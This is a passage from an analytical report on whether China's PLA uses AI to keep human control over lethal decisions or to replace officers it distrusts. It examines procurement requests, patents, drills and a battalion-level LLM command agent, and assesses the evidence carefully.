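Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) reach a view similar to Wortzel's in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report on whether the PLA is ready for war. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They conclude that sharing command between a commander and a commissar could limit initiative and cause disagreement in combat. They also think the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly identifying, attacking and assessing unplanned targets, such as the enemy destroyer in a wide stretch of sea.

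The interviews are limited because foreign crews meet the PLA in peacetime, when a Chinese captain has good reason to call headquarters before doing something that might start a war. His caution does not show how much freedom he would have in wartime. Jones and colleagues also deliberately looked for weaknesses in the PLA, because they think most studies dwell on its strengths.

If they are right about the delays, the PLA could shorten them by giving captains more discretion or by letting machines decide instead. A slow chain of command therefore creates a motive for autonomous weapons but doesn't show that the leadership will act on it. Wortzel goes further, writing that commanders, commissars and soldiers must increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making to run operations. This comes close to the combination that favours replacing officers with machines. But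 Wortzel is describing the coordination of operations, which decision-support software could handle while a person still approved each attack.

The Party is unlikely to solve the problem by abolishing commissars. Wortzel finds no debate in China about whether to keep them. The US Army's T2COM (2025) sees weaknesses in the system's unity of command but credits it with cohesion and accountability. The Party would lose that accountability if a drone made the decision instead.

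Two articles from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, disagree about the recent trend. *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* (2025) describes tighter control over the changes frontline units make to operational plans, and attributes this partly to distrust of the military among senior leaders, possibly including Xi. *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* (2026) describes frontline commanders who still turn their superiors' objectives into detailed tasks and use their forces independently to achieve them. One PLA Daily article it cites for this dates from February 2025, before the latest removals at the top, so it is not evidence of the effect of those removals.

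The 2025 article also reports that long-endurance drones flew around Taiwan eight times during that year's joint patrols, up from three in 2024, possibly to practise finding and striking fleeting targets. A crew on the ground can choose every target on such flights, so the increase, even combined with the finding about officers, does not show that drones were gaining discretion as officers lost it.

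The 2026 article predicts that the PLA will issue regulations defining when a commander may decide on the spot. These would be much better evidence than essays on flexibility, because they would state which decisions need no approval, and an analyst could compare them with the rules for a drone in the same situation.

### Forecasts of a looser PLA

A study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that Chinese military reformers were beginning to push for mission command (reported in Military Times, 2025). RAND expected that if the PLA fully embraced mission command, it would decide faster, adapt better and be more resilient when communications failed.

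According to RAND's January 2026 summary of its research, mission command could help the PLA meet the demands of future wars, but Beijing's preference for centralized political control is an obstacle. RAND describes several possible paths and does not treat the outcome as settled.

In one scenario, the Party's priorities prevail, the PLA resists delegation, and its decisions remain slow. In another, senior leaders embrace mission command but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. In that case, RAND (2026) expects more "skip-echelon command", where a senior commander bypasses the headquarters in between and gives orders directly to a unit far below. Some units would perform well, while others would exceed their authority and might provoke a crisis.

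Skip-echelon command would complicate the substitution thesis because it gives distrustful leaders another way to remove officers from a decision. Software that shows an admiral what a captain sees also lets the admiral choose the captain's targets, which would move the lethal decision to another person rather than to a machine. This works only while the communications link does. If leaders who relied on it expected heavy jamming, they would have to entrust the decision to either the captain or the drone, and their choice would be strong evidence of which thesis is right.

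### The removals and the timing of the AI programme

He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, was purged in October 2025. The Jamestown Foundation reviewed the PLA Daily from the following months and found signs that the purge would continue, though it concedes that such signs are easier to see in hindsight. After the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, only two of the commission's seven members remained. Jones and colleagues write that the PLA has purged a significant number of its operational commanders and may be choosing replacements for loyalty over skill.

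If distrust drives the PLA's interest in AI, the distrust should come first.

| Year | Military AI | Distrust and removals |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Xi calls for faster intelligentization | Xi voices doubts about the forces' loyalty and their leaders' ability to command |
| 2021 | A PLA Daily article calls decisions based on experience alone slow | |
| 2022 | Xi calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" | |
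| 2025 | | He Weidong falls in October |
| 2026 | PLA Daily writers forecast looser human control of combat systems | Investigations of Zhang and Liu in January; articles urging more freedom for officers from July |

The AI programme clearly began before these removals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Xi gave the order to speed up intelligentization in the same 2017 speech that set targets for mechanization and informatization. The order looks like the next stage of a long modernization plan. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) recounts that he repeated the call in 2022.

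But a leader may purge officers years after he begins to distrust them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The US Thinks China Is a ‘Near-Peer’ Threat. Does China Agree?* quotes another 2017 speech, in which Xi asked whether the armed forces would always follow the Party and whether leaders at every level could command in battle. He doubted their loyalty and skill in the same year that he called for more AI, so the order of events does not refute substitution.

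According to War on the Rocks, Chinese official media have criticised the PLA's ability to command for decades, and more often since Xi took charge. This is weak evidence that the PLA wants AI to substitute for its officers, because such an old worry cannot explain why the turn to AI came in 2017. Progress in the technology explains the date better.

A fairer test would be whether anything changed after October 2025. If the removals had given the AI programme a new purpose, new systems should move decisions away from local commanders, for example by letting only a higher headquarters set or cancel a drone's targets. The mission command series suggests the opposite. It began six months after the fall of Zhang and Liu, when distrust should have been near its height if the substitution thesis were right. Xi may trust the officers who survived, or he may not mind what theorists write as long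 as captains keep asking for permission.

If officers with long operational experience join the commission at or after the Party's fifth plenum, Xi would have less reason to rely on software for military advice. New members from political or disciplinary work would not ease the commission's shortage of experience. The PLA Daily's website shows that the PLA was studying the plenum's decisions in November 2026.

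### Comparing the services

The substitution thesis also implies that if leaders automate decisions because they distrust the officers making them, the services that have lost the most commanders should hand decisions to machines fastest. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, is the obvious place to test this because the purges have hit it hard.

Finding more automation in the Rocket Force than in other services would prove little. A missile steers itself to a target that planners may have chosen long before launch, so a missile force would be highly automated even if Xi trusted every officer in it. It is more useful to compare how much automation has increased in each service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software did 60% of the work of matching weapons to targets in the Rocket Force in 2022 and 70% in 2026, while the navy's share rose from 30% to 45%. That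 would count against the thesis, because automation would have grown more in the navy, even though the Rocket Force would still be more automated.

Even if software's share of the work rose faster in the Rocket Force, there might be another cause, such as a new type of missile. A slower rise could also mislead, because arrests of officers for corrupt purchasing can delay software purchases too. Software can also do more of the work without gaining the authority to attack, so an analyst would want to know whether a machine now makes a decision that a launch crew used to make.

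Every service of the PLA keeps secret the rules and settings that would show directly how much discretion its officers have. Outsiders can sometimes see which service asked for a system and what the system was required to do, so any outside assessment depends largely on procurement notices that name the buyer.

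## What the PLA asks companies to build

PLA procurement notices tend to be more specific than speeches or newspaper articles because bidders need to know what their product must do. They also describe work the PLA intends to pay for. The PLA's published requests for proposals (RFPs) show a strong interest in software that finds and follows targets, but contain very little about who or what would approve an attack.

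### How researchers read 9,000 requests

In a study published in February 2026, Probasco and colleagues used more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA had issued in 2023 and 2024. To find them, they searched a larger set of procurement documents for AI keywords and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify whether each document concerned AI. They also used the model to translate the requests into English and extract the main details. They checked some of its output, then read a large subset of the requests themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

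Their definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include data labelling, specialized chips and any hardware that may carry AI, so most of the 9,000 requests may have nothing to do with weapons. The researchers chose not to count requests by task, because some notices gave too little detail and others covered several tasks. Their statement that "most" targeting requests concerned the early steps of an attack is an impression from their reading, not a percentage. The published study also doesn't break down requests by service, so it cannot show whether the Rocket Force is automating faster than the navy.

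Most of the requests had relatively small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and does not expect much from any single project. That seems right, because a company might adapt commercial image-recognition software to pictures of ships in three months, but it could hardly develop and thoroughly test a weapon that chooses its own targets. Many notices also excluded companies that had operated for less than three years.

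### Requests by targeting step

The requests can be sorted by the six steps of an attack.

| Step | What the PLA asked for | Does it delegate the lethal decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sonar software that recognises submarines; image software that detects camouflaged people | No |
| Fix | Programs that identify a target by combining satellite radar, optical images and video | No |
| Track | Programs that follow ships using several kinds of sensor, or follow a target across several video views | No |
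| Target | Decision support for tactical choices; a network linking reconnaissance with supporting fire | Only if nobody has to approve the result |
| Engage | Better homing for torpedoes; software that helps missiles tell targets from their background | Only if the weapon may choose among targets |
| Assess | Drone software that measures damage to structures | No, unless the result triggers another attack |

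Most of the targeting requests fall in the first three rows, and a few are for damage assessment. In the example of the drone and the enemy destroyer, an officer using these products would still decide whether to sink the ship.

The request about camouflaged people deserves more attention than another request for a ship detector, because a person in a wood may be a soldier, a deserter or a farmer. But recognising people also helps a patrol avoid an ambush, so the request does not show that the PLA would let a machine shoot at people.

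Some of the requests may not concern attacks, because the Chinese word for "target", *mubiao*, can also mean any object that a program detects. Probasco and colleagues warn that this makes several requests about satellites ambiguous.

The concentration on early steps fits both the control thesis and the substitution thesis. Any military that wants to hit moving ships needs better sensors, and civilian companies already know how to recognise objects in images. The PLA can also remove human approval from an attack by changing an order or a software setting, and no procurement notice would record the change.

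### Eighty aircraft and a scheduling agent

One request was more closely related to lethal decisions. The PLA wanted a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can fly 80 aircraft by hand, so software would have to steer them and divide up the work. A commander with too few operators to check what the aircraft found would be tempted to let the software choose targets as well.

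However, the aircraft might be scouts, decoys or radio relays. The link's long range also suggests that the PLA wants to keep giving them orders, since drones meant to operate alone would have less need of a link. A distant headquarters could use the system to direct drones without going through officers near the front, and a person at that headquarters could still make the lethal decisions.

Another request was for a deep reinforcement learning system. In this kind of learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The system would support live feedback on "human or agent scheduling simulation models, control, and data". Scheduling presumably means deciding which vehicle does which job and when. Some of these assignments, such as sending a drone to photograph a destroyer, are not lethal decisions, but an agent that sends a drone to ram the destroyer has come very close to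 making one. The request covers human schedulers as well as agents and mentions simulation, so the PLA may have wanted a test bed for comparing the two.

The request for missiles that can tell targets from their background is also ambiguous. The PLA could use almost the same software to stop a missile from mistaking a wave for the destroyer a person chose, or to let the missile choose a warship itself.

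Probasco and colleagues also found requests for algorithms to resist jamming and networks to connect drones in a swarm. These requests fit the control thesis, because better links would let people supervise drones for longer. But drones also need links to share targets with each other, and every modern military wants radios that survive jamming.

### What public notices leave out

The collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems in it. The PLA published the notices partly to reach companies that had not worked for it before. It would more likely hire an established arms manufacturer under a secret contract to write the firing logic of a new missile. We should therefore expect to find no public RFP for a weapon that attacks without approval, whichever thesis is true. Not finding one is almost no evidence for either.

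Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later report. Those are the requests most likely to describe a machine that moves, searches and attacks. That report does not seem to have appeared. The newest titles in CSET's *Reports*, from September 2026, cover other subjects, such as chip smuggling and decision support in allied coalitions.

*China's AI Arsenal*, by the same researchers, mentions requests for robotic dogs and humanoid robots, including both hardware and software, but gives no details about how any of these machines would use force.

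A request also doesn't show that a company delivered a working product or that a unit adopted it. Outsiders can't easily check the researchers' reading of the RFPs, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers, citing sensitivity, don't reference them individually. They do invite questions about their sources.

### Does the PLA buy software because it distrusts its officers?

The study's summary states as fact that the PLA views decision-support systems as "a means of compensating for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps". The takeaways near the end say only that the PLA "may be" particularly interested in such systems because of a "lack of trust in the decision-making skills of its officer corps".

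For this claim, note 51 cites no RFP, only a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sam Bresnick, one of the study's three authors. CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), a notice of the essay, dates it to 31 December 2024, more than a year before the study appeared.

The study cites no individual RFPs. Other work by the same researchers quotes the requests at length, but none of the quoted passages gives officers' poor judgement as a reason for buying software. The RFPs show that the PLA wants decision support, but the study's explanation for this comes from outside the RFPs. The explanation may still be correct, since procurement officers rarely write down why their leaders want something, and they would be especially unlikely to write that the leaders think their officers are incompetent.

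The claim is about skill, and nothing in its wording suggests that the PLA fears its officers will disobey. It therefore does not support the loyalty version of the substitution thesis, which comes from Nouwens. *China's AI Arsenal* says that leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command", which sounds closer to the loyalty version, but it attributes the problem to limited battlefield experience.

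FPRI likewise describes AI as China's substitute for combat experience, citing detailed wargames, predictive models and war planning by algorithm. A wargame can train officers to make better decisions while still leaving those decisions to them. An inexperienced military might buy all of these products to keep its officers in charge.

Bresnick also writes in CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may inhibit its use of decision-support systems. Leaders might want software to make up for weak officers but be too attached to their own authority to use it well. In that case, the PLA would be handing less judgement to machines than its purchases suggest.

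The intended users matter too. Some RFPs sought software to predict political tensions and social unrest, and at least one sought to help operational-level commanders plan responses to major events. Commanders at that level and above would be buying help for themselves. Tools for captains and battalion commanders would be more consistent with doubts about officers' skill, but the study doesn't count requests by intended user, so it can't show how many were for them.

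Other militaries buy decision support without this motive. Probasco and colleagues compare the PLA's requests with America's Maven, Israel's Lavender and Ukraine's Delta. The Ukrainian army has plenty of combat experience and still wants software that combines its targeting data. A leadership that trusts its officers is therefore about as likely to request such software as one that doesn't.

Some RFPs suggest distrust of people, but they don't involve weapons. In one, the PLA asked for "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on the risky websites they had registered with. In others, it sought tools to screen the online activity of thousands of people or to search payment records for gambling. The researchers could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians, but they think some of the surveillance may be meant to catch insider threats.

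If the targets include officers, these requests show that a leadership that distrusts its military can also use software to watch officers while leaving decisions with them. That fits the Party's habit of controlling people through inspection and punishment. It is also weak evidence against the idea that distrust must lead to replacing officers with machines, weak because most militaries monitor their own staff.

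### Tenders and patents since 2025

More recent notices show the PLA adding large language models to its systems. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a command system for an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster" using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such a model might turn an officer's instruction to search a strait into separate tasks for 20 drones. It might also take an order to "clear" the strait as permission to attack, which would be a good reason to require confirmation. The published description does not make clear which decisions the model could make.

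Their other examples are less directly related to weapons. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 advanced Nvidia chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which could help sensors recognise equipment. McFaul and Bresnick wrote in April 2026 that they could not make comprehensive claims from their evidence about what the PLA had adopted.

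Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 article, which TechCentral reprinted as *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). One November 2024 tender sought robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosive hazards. Reuters could not establish whether any company had fulfilled it, according to the reprint in The Jerusalem Post. The documents also described drone swarms that track targets autonomously, which does not require the swarm to decide whether to fire.

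Taiwan News (2025) summarised the review as showing that China was using DeepSeek to develop autonomous weapons, which is more than its examples support. Taiwan News reports that about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations mentioned DeepSeek that year, but a tender can mention a language model for many reasons. OODA Loop's *How China Could Use DeepSeek for an Era of War*, which carries the same Reuters article, describes the records as clues to progress on autonomous target recognition and says the extent of deployment is a state secret.

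An inventor has to explain how a method works, so a patent on a drone swarm could show at exactly which step a human confirms an attack. But inventors also try to cover as many versions of an idea as they can, and may describe an attack without human confirmation to stop a competitor from claiming it. They can also file a patent without having a military customer, so patents are better evidence of what Chinese engineers can imagine than of what a commander would permit.

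Research papers have a similar weakness, because researchers can study a weapon that their military never orders. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in *The Diplomat* about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in Taiwan. The article describes an effort to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and allow strikes with minimal human oversight, which is much closer to delegation than anything in the published RFPs. Contract awards are better evidence of demand because they show that the PLA chose a supplier, though not that the product worked. CSET has also studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024.

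In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, mainly about American dependence on Chinese AI models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), it cites records in which the PLA sought servers to run models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees also cite cyber training systems with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick had quoted both phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui province, so the committees may well be describing the same purchase, in which case counting it twice would overstate the evidence.

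These purchases could matter indirectly by improving the PLA's software. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used leading OpenAI and Anthropic models for this purpose. More reliable software would make it easier to tell whether the PLA keeps humans in lethal decisions out of technical caution or to maintain political control.

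Lessons from foreign wars are another likely cause of these purchases. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns Chinese analysts' observations of the drone war in Ukraine into training, procurement and hardware. A unit that has watched drones destroy tanks in Ukraine has a reason to request drones, whatever Xi thinks of his officers.

### What Chinese experts doubt

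Chinese specialists have been less confident about this technology than the PLA's procurement requests might suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the arms industry wrote 16.

Many of the experts did not trust the software. They wrote that nobody could fully explain its output, that it might behave unpredictably in new conditions, and that an enemy could fool it with altered images or corrupted training data. Some argued that AI could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Others worried that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict, which might be one of the Party's reasons for keeping the decision to attack in human hands.

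They also saw problems with data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Specialists at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data was on paper and seldom digitized. Even data from a real battle might be hard to use, because in the confusion nobody could be sure what each sensor had recorded.

Some of the doubts apply directly to the drone and the destroyer. The experts noted that sensors have trouble telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters. A person who looked at the image before an attack might catch such an error, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop. But the experts also doubted that military networks could carry enough video from drones, which would make it harder for an operator to check the target.

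The experts mostly responded by proposing improvements, such as learning from small samples, simulating data, combining human knowledge with machine learning and working with commercial firms. The RFPs of 2023 and 2024 requested data fusion, clearer sensor images and civilian suppliers, and look much like attempts to carry out these proposals.

That supports the immature-technology explanation more than the control thesis. However, Bresnick deliberately limited the study to technology, standards and testing, so it can't show that political objections were absent. Authors may also have censored themselves. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese engineers think of AI in 2026.

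Newer Chinese writing suggests that the doubts will not stop the programme. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, and statements by senior officers. They report that the PLA considers intelligentization essential to its long-term goals, including matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century.

### Contract terms that would separate the theses

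An analyst would learn more from a few lines in a technical annex than from many more requests for target recognition, because a company that writes control software has to know what each user may do, what happens when a connection fails and what the system records. The wording in this table is invented, but a real contract would need to cover the same points.

| Contract term | Would favour control | Would favour substitution |
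|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation before firing | The weapon cannot fire until an operator confirms the target, however accurate it proves in tests | The weapon attacks ships without confirmation even while its link works |
| Behaviour after loss of link | The weapon abandons any attack that no person has approved | The weapon selects new targets, although a crew out of contact must hold fire |
| Changes to the target list | A named officer must approve each change | The software changes the list, and the local officer cannot remove an entry |
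| Logs sent to higher command | The log names the officer who approved each attack | The log reports officers who reject the software's choices |
| Lock-out of the local officer | The officer cannot fire without a code from above | The officer cannot cancel an attack that the software has chosen |

A requirement for human confirmation might only reflect immature technology if it lacked the words about accuracy. It would also mean little if the operator, or a headquarters at the start of a war, could turn it off.

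The rule for what a weapon does when it loses its communications link would be more revealing, because abandoning an attack is a real military disadvantage when the enemy is jamming. If the weapon finished an attack that a person had already approved, the rule would not be evidence for either thesis. If it chose new targets, the analyst would again have to compare it with a crew out of contact.

If only the theatre command can change a weapon's target list, the PLA does not fully trust the local crew, but people still decide what goes on the list. This restriction would become evidence for substitution if the weapon could also pick a ship from a listed class and attack it without approval.

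Engineers need logs to find faults, so a requirement to keep them would not prove anything about the PLA's willingness to let machines make lethal decisions. A log that names the approving officer gives the Party somebody to hold responsible, which fits the version of the control thesis based on punishment. A log that reports every refusal could weaken human control, because officers who knew that their superiors were counting refusals would soon stop refusing. The software would then choose the targets in practice, even though a human still formally approved them.

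The significance of a lock-out depends on which action it blocks. A lock-out that stops a captain from firing without permission keeps the decision with a higher commander, which is an old precaution with nuclear weapons. If it instead stopped the captain from cancelling a machine's attack, it would be the strongest evidence in the table for substitution driven by fears about loyalty, even if someone at headquarters could still cancel the attack.

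Some of these terms could appear in unclassified notices, since even ordinary office software needs user permissions and activity logs. Probasco and colleagues could search their collection for terms that specify who may assign an aircraft to attack and who may call it back. They could start with the original text of the request for a system to control 80 aircraft.

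## Exercises and trials of AI command tools

A unit can ignore or switch off a feature that a contract required, so analysts also want to know how troops use their equipment. In peacetime, exercises are the closest available evidence. Chinese state media report on many of them, but usually describe the weapons and terrain without saying who decided to fire.

### What a useful report would contain

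If the PLA rehearsed an attack on an enemy destroyer, using an old hull as the target, a useful report of the exercise would have to identify who authorised the attack and at what level of command, or state that nobody did. A drone crew that approves its own attacks has discretion that a crew relaying an order from the theatre command lacks.

The report would also need to cover a test without communications. Exercise controllers can jam the drone's link and watch what the drone does, and cut off a nearby captain at the same time to see whether he is allowed to fire.

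Information about disagreements between the operator and the software would be the rarest. An exercise in which the two always agree cannot show whether the operator was free to refuse. If the software labels a contact a destroyer and the operator thinks it is a ferry, an observer would want to know whose judgement prevailed and whether anyone criticised the operator afterwards.

### Reports from August to November 2026

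In August, China Military Online, the PLA's English-language news site, released footage of soldiers training with robot dogs and small drones. The one-sentence caption to *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) answers none of these questions. It does not state what the dogs were for, and a robot dog can carry a rifle, a camera or ammunition.

The equally short caption to China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), from the same week, describes army drones scouting and striking an "unidentified" unmanned boat. The word may only be a loose translation for a target that stood in for the enemy. If meant literally, it would be alarming, because somebody should identify a boat before attacking it.

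China.com gave a little more detail about a similar strike, possibly the same one, shown in a state television documentary. An army drone operated by Zhao Lichuan, of an army brigade, hit a fast boat at sea with a missile. A named operator makes it unlikely that the drone acted alone. However, it is unclear from the account whether an army drone attacking at sea would have needed permission from its own brigade, the navy or a joint headquarters.

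A September drill at the Air Force Aviation University was much better documented. People's Daily Online described step by step how cadets defended a radar site against infiltrators. A drone automatically marked the position, speed and equipment of three enemy groups. When the drone found a command vehicle, the commander tapped a screen to send the strike order, and simulated fire hit the area. Earlier, jamming had filled the drone's picture with static, and the cadets restored it by changing frequency.

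A person therefore approved an attack on a crewed vehicle, which most reports do not establish. But the instructor in charge boasted that it took only tens of seconds to go from detection to damage assessment. The commander had a fraction of that time to check the vehicle, using a picture from the drone. The cadets also solved the jamming problem before anyone had to decide what a drone with no link should do. This was a university course, so an operational brigade may work differently.

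The most informative report concerns officers' authority to attack targets. In November, PLA Daily reporters visited an air-defence brigade of the 71st Group Army, where a company commander surnamed Li had identified a target and ordered his crew to shoot it down. Li said he used to report each radar contact to his superiors and wait for them to assess it. Under what he called mission command, a fire unit's commander may now assess and attack targets on his own within his assigned area.

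In an earlier exercise against the air force, two jets flew low through a mountain pass and reached the brigade's position while its crews were still passing reports up the chain of command. This gave the brigade good reason to change, and it let the company commander decide whether to fire, though it could have automated the decision. In a war the decision could be lethal, since the aircraft might have pilots in them.

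This is better evidence of officers' discretion than the year's essays on mission command, because a unit was applying the idea. It is modest evidence against the substitution thesis. But the newspaper had been promoting mission command since July, and its reporters presumably looked for a brigade that practised it. The brigade has also linked its units in one network that carries orders as data, so a superior may still be able to watch Li's screen and stop him. The reporters did not mention what Li is allowed to do if the network fails.

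The word "autonomous" can mislead in reports of exercises. China Military Online's *New 8x8 Wheeled Armored Vehicles Engage in Combat Training* (2026) describes an "autonomous coordinated training exercise" that an armoured infantry company of the 76th Group Army held with drones in October. In the Chinese text, *zizhu* ("autonomous") describes the company's training, apparently meaning that the company ran the drill itself. A keyword search for autonomous drones would still return the report.

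### Defence against drones

Counter-drone exercises are the easiest to misread as a sign of willingness to let machines make lethal decisions. The target is a machine, so a gun that fires on it automatically kills nobody if it identifies the target correctly. Defenders also have very little time, because a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 24 seconds. A person could approve one shot in that time, but not fifty.

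The best-known example from 2026 is a live-fire drill by a brigade of the 75th Group Army, which state television showed on 4 October. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes the drill. Radar detected a dense, low-flying drone swarm. Lasers and microwave weapons broke up its formation, interceptor drones attacked those that got through, and anti-aircraft guns fired at the rest. The controllers then ruled that the enemy had discovered the position, so the troops had to move and set up again, continuing into the night.

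Feng does not say who authorised any of this. Either software or a crew may have assigned each drone to a weapon, and the interceptor drones may have chosen their own targets. A soldier told the broadcaster that the drill tested how well personnel assess complex threats, so people had some part in it. The broadcaster also said that a combined missile and gun system can "operate independently", but the rest of the sentence contrasts this with working in a network, so the phrase probably refers to a crew fighting alone.

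If the lasers did fire automatically, that would be weak evidence, as with other defences against fast or massed attacks. A finding that the military required a person to approve each shot at a swarm, and accepted that some drones would get through as a result, would be stronger evidence, because it would show the kind of reluctance the control thesis predicts.

A Rocket Force brigade's simulated drill comes slightly closer to that. PLA Daily reporters watched a commander confirm the identity of an approaching drone, rate the threat as high and order his teams to their stations. Jamming failed, and the drone closed from five kilometres to one while a computer corrected the weapon's aim. The reporters did not record who fired. The commander also faced only one drone, not a swarm that might have pressed him to leave the decision to the machine.

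In another drill by the 75th Group Army, exercise controllers ruled that a battalion commander had been killed. His political instructor, surnamed Ying, took over, worked out the path of an enemy drone formation and directed the companies' fire against it, according to PLA Daily. In August, Science and Technology Daily covered a drill in which another political instructor, Wang Xiaoming, commanded drones that dived on enemy obstacles with breaching charges.

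Every army has a human second-in-command, so these drills provide little evidence about machines. But they suggest an option that both theses leave out. A Party that doubts a commander's loyalty could train its own political officers to direct the drones, so that a person it trusts stays involved in the decision. Two reports are not enough to show that this is a policy, and Wang was in the news because he had just won a national award, so his case may not be typical.

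| Exercise in 2026 | Who authorised fire? | At what level? | What happened without a link? | Did officer and machine disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dogs and drones, August | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Air Force Aviation University, September | The commander | Command post of a cadet exercise | The crew restored the link | Not reported |
| 75th Group Army counter-drone drill, October | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
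| 71st Group Army air defence, November | The company commander | Fire unit | Not reported | Not reported |

Even a full account of an exercise would describe only one unit. Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that PLA units were testing counter-drone equipment and tactics separately, and might duplicate each other's work or lack a common procedure. Yam News, which summarised the article, counted such training in at least four theatre commands. One brigade may let a gun fire automatically while another requires a captain's approval, without a policy requiring either.

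### The battalion-level agent

The most widely reported trial of 2026 involved an AI agent for battalion commanders. A team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology published the work on 12 March in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The fullest English account, CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), describes software that uses large language models to read incoming battlefield reports. The software combines fragments from several sources, filters out irrelevant details, and shows the commander where the dangers are and what is still unknown.

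The researchers tested the agent in a simulated landing, as troops and armour pushed inland from a beach. They compared it with five military experts who had served an average of 12 years and had done research on amphibious warfare. Under simulated jamming, the agent recalled important data with more than 90% accuracy, and the experts did worse.

The main reported result was a 43% gain in speed, but press accounts differ on what was compared. According to CW Pakistan, the agent let the command team act 43% faster "than before", so in this account people made the decisions with a better tool. In The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, the AI itself made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders, which suggests that the machine competed against people.

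It is also unclear whether the 43% refers to a cut in decision time or an increase in speed. A decision that used to take ten minutes would take 5 minutes 42 seconds in the first case and about seven minutes in the second.

Neither account reports whether the decisions were good. Faster decisions help little if they are bad, so a reader would also need to know how many simulated soldiers died and whether the landing succeeded. Five people are also too few to measure a difference precisely. If the same experts played the landing first without the agent and then with it, some of the gain could have come from practice.

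A person probably made the final decision, since both outlets describe the agent as a tool to assist commanders. Neither outlet suggests that the agent could order fire or reports whether any of the experts rejected its advice. If the agent filters out a message about civilians near the beach, the commander could approve the bombardment without knowing that they are there. But an agent that points out missing information could make a commander more careful.

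The claim that the PLA has "deployed" the agent seems to come from the press. It appears in the headline and opening of the South China Morning Post's story, preserved in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, though the opening says "reportedly deployed". CW Pakistan attributes a weaker claim to the paper, that the team had embedded the agent in a command platform that can support a battalion. It also reports the authors' suggestion that their tool may be the first of its kind integrated into frontline operations, which is closer to deployment. But neither outlet names a battalion that uses the agent, and The Defense Post describes the system as being in testing.

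Similar headlines have been disputed before. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing an earlier paper in the same journal, reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its "military AI" to commercial chatbots with no human involvement. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of the chatbots, fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) checked the Chinese text and found that the researchers had only proposed a design for a military AI. Their experiments consisted of three prompts and three answers, apparently entered by hand.

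The 2026 story may still be right despite the mistake about that paper. Huang's team appears to have built and tested something, whereas the earlier researchers had mostly theorised. They had also intended their agent to suggest how a battle might develop "for human final decision-making", in Pekingnology's translation.

The 2026 agent fits the substitution thesis better than most PLA purchases because it would help battalion commanders, whose inexperience is said to worry the leadership. CW Pakistan adds, without giving evidence, that PLA personnel tend to avoid taking responsibility for decisions. If so, officers may have a motive for relying on software that is unrelated to Xi's distrust. A major who fears punishment for a wrong decision may be glad to follow a machine's recommendation and blame it later. Officers could then hand judgement to software even if their leaders preferred them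 to decide.

### The commander in the laboratory

Two years earlier, Chinese researchers had gone further, but only in simulation. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (2024), Chen reported on a "virtual commander" at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. A team led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing gave it supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, and confined it to the laboratory.

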